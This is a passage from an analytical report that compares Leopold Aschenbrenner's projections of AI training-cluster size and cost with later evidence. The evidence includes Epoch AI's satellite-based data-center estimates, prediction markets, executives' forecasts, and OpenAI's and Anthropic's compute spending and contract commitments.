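| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

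Each year in this table, investment roughly doubles while the cost of the largest cluster grows 2.3 times. The largest cluster's share of the world's annual spending therefore rises from about 3% in 2024 to an eighth in 2030. Aschenbrenner expected this because he thought a few leading labs would come to hold more of the chips. He compared his numbers with the chipmaker AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips by 2027. He estimated that this implied more than $700 billion of total AI spending, compared with the $1 trillion he expected that year.

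So far, the world has spent more than Aschenbrenner projected. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put capital expenditure at a little over $1 trillion for 2026, twice the figure in the table, and expected about $2 trillion in 2027. According to Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?*, he expected a total of about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, compared with about $8 trillion on Aschenbrenner's path. But Patel expected the money to buy less power, forecasting 70 gigawatts of new capacity in 2028, while Aschenbrenner's 20% of US electricity production is about 97 gigawatts.

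S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) forecasts slower growth. It put revenue from AI infrastructure at $337 billion in 2025 and predicted that the market would pass $1 trillion per year by the end of the decade. That implies growth of about a quarter per year rather than a doubling, though S&P Global may be counting fewer kinds of spending than Patel. If the whole world spent only a little over $1 trillion in 2030, a single trillion-dollar cluster would take nearly all of it.

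### A tenth of the money may be enough

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would be enough for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Developers might then use the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. They might also need it for AGI if that turned out to be harder than he expected.

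By the calculations above, the largest cluster would cost $83 billion to $150 billion in 2028. If he is right about AGI, the last tenfold increase would come after AI could do most office work, and companies or governments would be deciding whether to pay for it in a very different economy. The trend up to 2024 is weak evidence of what they would choose. If he is wrong, investors would have to fund the same increase before AI could do that work. His prediction of AGI doesn't depend on anyone building a trillion-dollar cluster.

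### What executives predicted

Some executives expected costs to rise even faster than Aschenbrenner did. In Amodei and Midha's *Improving AI*, a September 2023 interview, Anthropic's chief executive said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models "on the order of $1B" in 2024, and models of several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. At the upper end, costs would have grown tenfold per year.

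In 2024 he began to give later dates. According to The Decoder, he expected models costing close to $1 billion later that year or early the next. In mid-2024, Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quoted him as expecting "ten or a hundred billion" between 2025 and 2027. Later in 2024, in an interview that DatacenterDynamics reported, he expected a few billion dollars in 2025 and more than $10 billion in 2026. He said that by 2027 companies would probably aim to build $100 billion clusters.

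Amodei's early figures were much too high as predictions about training runs, but more accurate as predictions about clusters. Grok 4's training run, the most expensive documented run of 2025, cost about $490 million. That was less than he had predicted for 2024 and between a tenth and a twentieth of what he had thought possible for 2025. But the chips for GPT-4.5 alone cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion in 2024, and the largest data centers of 2026 cost tens of billions. Amodei may also have changed what he was counting, since he spoke of "models" in 2023 and of "clusters" by late 2024.

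Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) cited a report by The Information that the two companies were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate. It would start up in 2028 as the last of five phases, after a smaller fourth-phase machine around 2026. The cost estimate came from one person who had spoken to Altman and another who had seen some of Microsoft's early figures. The Decoder added that an expansion by 2030 might need up to five gigawatts. Aschenbrenner cited the plan as a sign that his 2028 row was realistic, although five gigawatts is only half the power in that row.

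The companies did not carry out the plan in that form. Stargate became the name of a larger, multi-site program that OpenAI runs with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the program's budget at $500 billion and its expected capacity at more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, of which 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026. Microsoft may still get a $100 billion data center before 2028. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost more than that when complete in September 2027.

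### Altman's $7 trillion

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Altman planned to raise up to $7 trillion, the largest sum of the period. Many people mocked the figure. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, compared it with the world's chip sales in 2023, which were a thirteenth as large. Aschenbrenner thought it looked "less crazy" next to his own projections, since he expected the world to invest $8 trillion in 2030 alone.

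Altman wanted the $7 trillion to expand the world's supply of computing power, with new chip factories as well as data centers, not to build a single cluster. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’* reports a plan for 36 factories, to be built over several years. Metz and Mickle, in *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, put the cost of one factory at up to $43 billion. At that price, 36 factories would cost about $1.5 trillion, so most of the money must have been for something else, presumably the data centers and their equipment.

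Altman also sought TSMC's cooperation, but its chairman, C. C. Wei, called him "too aggressive for me to believe". By September 2024 Altman had reduced the plan to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to nine people who spoke to Metz and Mickle. The episode is weak evidence about what AI will cost, because a founder raising money has reason to ask for more than he expects to get. But it shows that in 2024 neither investors nor the main chipmaker would commit to spending on the scale of Aschenbrenner's last row.

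### Forecasting markets

On the website Manifold, users bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. Manifold's *$1T AI training cluster before 2031?* directly tests Aschenbrenner's forecast. The cluster's value includes the computers, building, cooling and networking, minus depreciation, but not the power plant. The computers must be training one model together, but they don't have to exchange results at every step, so a group of distant data centers could qualify. The trillion-dollar threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, so inflation makes it easier to reach.

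The probability on the Manifold market has been around 60%. It was 63% in September 2024, when 20 people had traded, 58% in November 2025, when 25 had, and 65% at another point. These estimates come from very few people, with little at stake. Their trades totaled about 7,000 units of play money, and Manifold gives each new user 1,000.

Traders on Manifold were more confident about a $100 billion cluster and less confident about a 100-gigawatt training run. *$100B AI training cluster before 2029?* stood at 83% in July 2025, with 45 traders. *100GW AI training run before 2031?* stood at 37% in April 2025, with 13 traders, one of whom called 100 gigawatts "bonkers" because chips were becoming more efficient. The gap between 37% and about 60% makes sense if a trillion-dollar cluster would use far less than 100 gigawatts, but with so few traders it could also be chance.

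## What satellite images and permits show about the largest data centers

Developers now publish little about their training runs, but they can't hide their data centers. AI data centers give off so much heat that most of their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, and their owners normally need public permits for the backup generators. SemiAnalysis uses satellite images for a data center model it sells to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its estimates, so anyone can compare them with Aschenbrenner's projection.

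### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and the images themselves. Outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. The researchers count the cooling units and the fans on each, and they estimate how much heat such a unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates how much power the computers can draw:

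*IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*IT power* is the most power that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting. Cooling also takes electricity, so Epoch AI assumes that the whole site needs 1.2 times the IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for most other owners.

A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implies 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit document implies almost exactly the same amount.

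If the owner has disclosed how many chips a site contains, Epoch AI calculates the IT power from that number instead, which is more reliable. Usually it has to estimate the number of chips from the IT power. To do this, it assumes that the site contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before the site opened, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

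Epoch AI estimates a data center's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. When it launched the database, it gave a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The two prices are nearly equivalent because IT power includes other equipment and is about 14% larger than server power. Epoch AI uses one price for every site and year because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Its cost estimates are therefore its power estimates multiplied by a constant, and they are not evidence of what any company paid.

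The power estimates are uncertain too. A cooling unit's true capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it, but the researchers had partly tuned the model on those same cases. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When they mistook one type of cooling for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so the model doesn't work on them.

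Analysts can rank the same sites differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* noted that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

The latest version of Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The missing sites matter less for identifying the largest data center than for estimating the total, because the researchers look for the largest sites first. They include a planned site only once construction has begun, so they can see at most two or three years ahead.

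### Growth up to early 2025

Before this database existed, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public reports on about 500 AI computing systems from 2019 to early 2025. It fitted trends to the 57 systems that had ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. The computing power of these systems grew 2.5 times per year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times per year. Hardware cost grew 1.9 times per year and power demand 2.0 times.

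The leading system in March 2025 was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built to train its Grok models. It had 200,000 chips, used hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts of power. If the trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, use $200 billion of hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

Its computing power would equal about 20 million H100s, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2030. It would cost about $290 billion with buildings included in Epoch AI's proportions. At the same growth rate, a site would cost a trillion dollars by the spring of 2032. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but that electricity would be the main obstacle.

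The baseline growth rate may be too slow for frontier labs because it includes government and university systems. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7 times per year. The dataset also covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power.

### The record since 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had grown 3.3 times per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and by May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 760,000. The trend is based on only ten data points over less than two years. When the researchers randomly varied the data within its likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times per year, which includes the slower rate that Pilz and colleagues found.

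Colossus 2, also in Memphis and owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, took the lead soon afterward. The database's latest version lists it at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, close to the figure of about 1.5 million from extending the June trend line to early December 2026.

Power has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of 2.3 times per year. This trend is more useful for forecasting cost, because the price per gigawatt has been roughly constant.

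Both growth rates are close to those in Aschenbrenner's projection, 3.2 times per year for computing power and 2.3 times for cost.

### How long the largest sites took to build

| Site | Work began | First chips in use | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 (under 4 months) | 340 megawatts in July 2025 (15 months) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | 946 megawatts in June 2026 (15 months) |
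| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | 824 megawatts in November 2026 (29 months) |
| Meta Hyperion | December 2024 | End of 2028, projected (4 years) | 2,064 megawatts at the end of 2029, projected (5 years) |

xAI built Colossus 1 so quickly partly because it refitted an existing building that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, 100,000 H100s were running there little more than four months after work began. SpaceXAI no longer uses the site itself. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

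Colossus 2 also started from an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that xAI installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The site is one of the better documented because SpaceX disclosed the site's chips and their power in a filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI used those numbers to calculate 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026. Estimates were about 850 megawatts from the visible cooling equipment and about 900 from the power equipment, so the methods agree to within about 10%.

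Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of OpenAI's Stargate program, and its builders started on empty land. It has eight similar buildings with 103 megawatts of IT power each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first building to September 2025. Oracle, which owns the chips, said a year later that it had delivered six buildings to OpenAI. The November 2026 date for the last two is an inference from Building 8, which in March 2026 looked about as complete as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

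Inferences of this kind can be wrong by months. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI had counted about 600 megawatts at Abilene as operational on April 1, 2026, but three weeks later a post by Oracle implied that only 200 were. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Companies also differ on whether a site becomes "operational" when it first draws power or when the chips are in use.

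Hyperion, in Louisiana, has taken the longest because it is waiting for electricity. In September 2026, three of its nine buildings were complete and their cooling equipment was nearly finished. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects no computing capacity there until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas power plants next to the site. A third plant is due in 2029.

Data centers that have reached one gigawatt so far took a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing, according to Epoch AI. Build times vary widely, mainly because of how soon each site got electricity. Abilene's first two buildings could use a substation from 2022, and xAI brought its own turbines, while Meta's site depends on power plants that Entergy has yet to finish.

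### The largest sites compared with Aschenbrenner's rows

Aschenbrenner starts his projection in August 2022, so the most natural date for each row is August of that year.

| Row | Projected cluster | Largest site that Epoch AI knows of | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | IT power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 megawatts, billions of dollars | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 megawatts | $5.3 billion |
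| 2026 | 1 million, 1 gigawatt, tens of billions | Colossus 2, June 2026 | 1.1 million | 946 megawatts | $36 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 gigawatts, hundreds of billions | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin, projected for May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2,263 megawatts | $86 billion |

The 2024 row is a weak test because he published it in June of that year, when xAI was already building Colossus 1. The 2026 row was a real prediction, and it was accurate in every column.

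But he was predicting the size of training clusters, and Epoch AI measures whole sites. SpaceX's filing describes Colossus 2 as a series of clusters, the first two with about 110,000 processors each. SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Nobody has shown that a million H100-equivalents there have trained one model together. A site of the size he projected existed on time, but there may not have been a single training cluster that large.

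Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest known plan for 2028, would have about half the projected computing power and use less than a quarter of the projected electricity. Its electricity use falls further short because it would need only half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, while he assumed one kilowatt. Its estimated cost of $86 billion is below his "hundreds of billions" but within the $83 billion to $150 billion that his assumptions imply.

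### Is growth slowing, or are sites missing from the data?

When Epoch AI published the seven-month trend in June 2026, it expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and the record to return to the trend after that. It projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data center company QTS and possibly meant for Meta, would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and that Hyperion would have 3.7 million in January 2028.

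The researchers have since lowered both projections. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* now projects only 2.25 million at that site, and the researchers expect Hyperion to reach 2.8 million a year later than before. Cedar Rapids is therefore the largest known site projected for January 2028. The seven-month trend would require about 5.3 million by then, and Aschenbrenner's path would require about 5 million by then and 10 million in August.

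Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* changed the chips expected at Cedar Rapids to include more of Nvidia's B300 and fewer of its newer Rubin chips, but left power and cost unchanged. This revision is therefore weak evidence about construction. The delay at Hyperion is a stronger sign of slower growth, because it comes from the supply of electricity.

The shortfall in power is similar. If power doubled every ten months from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts in the latest data, it would reach about 3.1 gigawatts in January 2028. Epoch AI projects that the largest site at that date will be Colossus 2, with about 1.5 gigawatts.

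The database could be missing the future record holder. It covers less than half of the world's AI computing power and leaves out projects that have not broken ground. xAI needed only 15 months to reach 946 megawatts at Colossus 2, so a company could still start a site in early 2027 and hold the record a year later. Meta could also find temporary power for Hyperion's finished buildings, whereas Epoch AI assumes that all nine will wait for the gas plants. Epoch AI also sometimes raises its estimates. In early November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at the June figure of 946 megawatts, second to New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts. Within a month, the estimate for Colossus 2 was 300 megawatts higher.

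A three-gigawatt site would be hard to miss, because if it took the usual two years or more to build, workers would already have cleared the land. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could plausibly become the largest and concluded that growth was unlikely to exceed the current trend through 2028. It also considers delays more likely than early openings, and the largest plans support that view. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 gigawatts for the Wisconsin site by late 2027. Microsoft has since changed the design, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 megawatts of IT power, and about 2.7 gigawatts in total, in May 2028. Even that date assumes an average building time for nine buildings, and workers were still grading the land for them in May 2026.

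The largest single site will therefore probably grow more slowly than the trend in 2027 and early 2028, though the next revision could easily change the size of the slowdown. The industry's total computing power could still grow at the old rate if companies build more sites of similar size. In the latest data only two sites have more than a gigawatt of IT power, but Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and SpaceXAI each have a site that Epoch AI expects to exceed 1.5 gigawatts by the end of 2029.

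### What a trillion-dollar site would require

At $38 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars buys about 26 gigawatts of IT power, roughly a quarter of the 100 gigawatts in the last row of Aschenbrenner's table. This is close to the earlier figure of 23 gigawatts for server power. With cooling, the site would draw 32 to 37 gigawatts.

Going from 1,246 megawatts to 26 gigawatts takes 4.4 doublings. If each doubling takes ten months, starting in December 2026, the largest site would cost a trillion dollars by August 2030. Starting from the 946 megawatts of June 2026 gives June 2030. Both dates agree with Aschenbrenner's "2030".

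For this to happen, the record has to keep doubling every ten months for nearly four more years, and the trend so far covers little more than two years. If the doubling time is a year, as Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the date moves to the spring of 2031. The date would be about the same if Fairwater Wisconsin sets the record in May 2028 as planned and the ten-month trend resumes from there. The known shortfall alone would therefore delay the date by less than a year, provided growth returns to its old rate.

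The price per gigawatt also has to stay the same. If it rises, a smaller site would cost a trillion dollars, so the trend would reach that milestone sooner. At $60 billion per gigawatt, the top of Nvidia's range, a trillion dollars buys only 17 gigawatts, which the trend would reach in January 2030.

The reported costs of Meta's Hyperion project give some independent support for Epoch AI's prices. Meta announced the project as a $10 billion investment in December 2024, according to Fortune (2026). Later, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reported a commitment of more than $50 billion for 5 gigawatts of IT capacity, while The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* put the projected cost above $200 billion. Epoch AI's prices can explain the gap between these two figures, since 5 gigawatts would cost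 about $60 billion for land, buildings and utilities, and about $190 billion with the computing hardware. The $50 billion figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

Hyperion at its full planned size would therefore be worth about $200 billion. Epoch AI counts only the parts of the plan for which it has evidence, which come to 2,064 megawatts and $78 billion by the end of 2029.

A trillion-dollar, 26-gigawatt site would be much larger than anything now under construction. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts and would cost about $600 billion at the same price per gigawatt. Entergy's ten planned gas plants for Hyperion, with 7.5 gigawatts, would raise Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. That implies the state now has less than 25 gigawatts, which is less than the trillion-dollar site would need. Whether anyone could build such a site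 by 2030 depends on how fast suppliers can deliver turbines, transformers and chips.

### Training across several campuses

A company may not need a 26-gigawatt site if it can train one model at several smaller ones. Pilz and colleagues expected developers to do this when they could no longer get enough power in one place.

Distance makes training harder because links between cities carry less data, with more delay, than cables inside a building. A developer can reduce the traffic by placing a complete copy of the model at each site. Each site then trains its copy on different data, and the sites exchange only the adjustments to the model. A model's attempts in reinforcement learning are easier to spread across sites because they don't depend on each other.

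Companies are already building for training across multiple data centers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* calls Microsoft's Fairwater sites a blueprint for distributed supercomputing. SemiAnalysis, as cited in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, judged Colossus 1 the largest single cluster operating in 2025, leaving aside Google, which it considered the best at training across data centers. According to Epoch AI, multi-campus clusters were still uncommon in June 2026, and developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

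Which cluster is largest can depend on whether linked sites count as one. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site except Colossus 2. In Texas, Stargate Abilene is 20 kilometers from a second Stargate site in Shackelford County, for which Epoch AI projects another 3.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch lists the two separately because it generally counts buildings as one data center only if they are less than 10 kilometers apart. If OpenAI linked the two sites, they would form a cluster of about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the projected size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

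The rule also requires a shared owner or operator. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site. What would have been a single data center is therefore counted as two.

The most sensible test of whether several sites count as one cluster is whether their chips train one model together, as Aschenbrenner expected his cluster to do. Manifold's market on the trillion-dollar cluster applies the same rule. Sites don't count as one cluster merely because they supply the same lab. Anthropic uses New Carlisle, Colossus 1 and a site at Lake Mariner, New York, which together have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2. But New Carlisle has Amazon's chips, Colossus 1 has Nvidia's and Lake Mariner has Google's, so training one model on all of them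 would be very awkward.

Outsiders can rarely tell which data centers are working on the same model. Satellite images don't show it, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a site or how much of it. Its record for single sites could therefore miss the largest training cluster if that cluster spans several campuses. Linking sites would make a trillion-dollar cluster easier to power, but the chips would cost just as much. Even if OpenAI linked the whole Stargate program, the 9 gigawatts expected by 2029 would cost about $340 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt.

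## What company accounts and filings show

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity, so their bills show how much they use, even where satellite images don't show which lab is using a site. Anthropic's bills became easier to study on October 26, 2026, when it published a prospectus, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes its figures more reliable than leaked ones. Most figures for OpenAI come from court testimony, press reports and its own disclosures about electricity. Google and Meta use their chips for many purposes besides their AI labs, so their accounts reveal little about what the labs use.

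### How much the labs spend

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has roughly tripled each year. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

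OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold per year, as chips became more efficient. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's capacity is less certain. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's compute bill for that year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or OpenAI may have overestimated that capacity.

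Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the compute stocks of five labs at the end of 2025:

| Lab | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
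| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's true totals are arguably higher, because cloud companies such as Microsoft also run the labs' models for their own customers. Counting the chips they use for this would add roughly 25% to each lab's total.

A lab pays much less for compute each year than it costs to build the data centers it rents. Epoch AI uses a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for data centers. At that rate, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost roughly $50 billion to $70 billion to build, depending on how much of the power goes to cooling. That is three to four times what OpenAI paid for compute in 2025. Epoch AI also reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the data centers would cost about $330 billion to $460 billion.

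Some of Anthropic's recent growth in spending reflects higher prices for the same computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion, about half its compute bill, on short-term contracts. According to its amended prospectus, such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% since the start of the year.

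### Compute did not cause most of Anthropic's net loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and another $23.3 billion for the third quarter. These losses are far larger than its compute bill and came almost entirely from *convertible notes*, which are loans that turn into shares. When a company's valuation rises, the shares it owes noteholders are worth more, and it records the increase as an expense even though it pays no cash.

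This expense and similar revaluations made up $21.9 billion, or 94%, of the third-quarter net loss, according to EconoTimes. For the first half, the operating loss, which includes all compute costs, was $693 million, less than 1% of the net loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the first-half loss to revalued notes and reports that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period.

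Compute explains much of the operating loss. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Some reports attribute Anthropic's loss to compute and others to the notes. Both can be right if the first refer to the operating loss and the second to the net loss.

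### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic left the overall total for its compute commitments blank in its October prospectus, so those reporting on it had to add up the contracts themselves, and their totals differed widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives its figure in the title. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

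Anthropic filled in the total, $895.4 billion, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. About $447.5 billion of that falls due by the end of 2030. The November 10 amendment raised the two figures to $900.9 billion and $451.6 billion. Most of the apparent growth since October comes from more complete counting, but some contracts did grow. The commitment to Google's cloud service, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

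The table lists some of the largest and best-documented contracts.

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Reported amount | Length or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing | At least $121.3 billion | Anthropic owes the minimum even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | At least $110.0 billion | Same |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | At least $44.9 billion | Same |
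| Broadcom | Google's TPU chips | Over $160 billion | Five-year lease for more than 1 gigawatt |
| Nscale and Lambda | Cloud computing | Up to $86 billion | Not reported |
| SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25 billion per month | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice to cancel |
| Volta Infra | 133 megawatts in Norway | $10 billion | Six years |
| TeraWulf | 401 megawatts | Not reported | 20-year lease |

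The first three amounts come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The next two come from a draft of the prospectus, as reported in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, and may have changed since. The five-year lease comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, the SpaceX and TeraWulf terms from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the Norwegian deal from a report by the news site Forkast.

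Chips become obsolete within a few years, but a building and its power supply last for decades. Long leases like TeraWulf's help explain why payments continue until 2045. Anthropic is also planning its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct. The company expects it to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

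### How much of it Anthropic could avoid paying

About $213.8 billion of the November 2 total, or 24%, belongs to contracts that include a right to terminate or that begin only if certain conditions are met. These conditions can include the supplier raising money, securing a site or getting regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this uncertainty concerns later years, since such contracts account for only $4.3 billion, or 6%, of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months.

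At $1.25 billion per month, the SpaceX deal would cost $45 billion over three years, but a right to cancel with 90 days' notice limits the firm commitment at any time to less than $4 billion.

The remaining $680 billion or so is firmer, but Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity. If a supplier can't borrow enough to buy chips or finish a building, the capacity may come late or never, and Anthropic's payments would presumably fall too. The total could also turn out too low, because it leaves out contracts that don't set a fixed amount and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts.

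Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic bases its orders on a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay its suppliers if demand disappointed. If it still follows that rule, the contracts are closer to a minimum than to its best guess of what it will need. However, Anthropic has an obvious interest in reassuring investors that its orders are cautious.

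### What OpenAI has agreed to pay

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In September 2026, Parekh (2026) gave a figure of $750 billion in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*.

Differences in what was counted could explain much of the fall in OpenAI's total, so the fall doesn't prove that the company cancelled half its contracts. The two totals may cover different periods, and companies often announce plans before signing binding contracts. Anthropic's total rose from $517 billion in press reports in early September to $900.9 billion in November, partly because reporters and the company counted different things. Until OpenAI publishes a breakdown like Anthropic's, its plans for 2026 and 2027 are better evidence of what it will spend than either total.

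### Training, experiments and serving customers

Labs use compute both for research and development and for *inference*, which means running finished models, mostly to answer customers' requests. The research share includes final training runs and the experiments that precede them. The table compares the available figures. Epoch AI compiled them from company filings and press reports, except those for OpenAI and Anthropic's first half of 2026.

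| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $9.7 billion | $2.4 billion | 80% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

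Z.ai's research share is high because it had few customers, with revenue of only $27 million in those six months. OpenAI serves around a billion users, so it needs far more chips for inference. Research also took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024, when it had fewer users.

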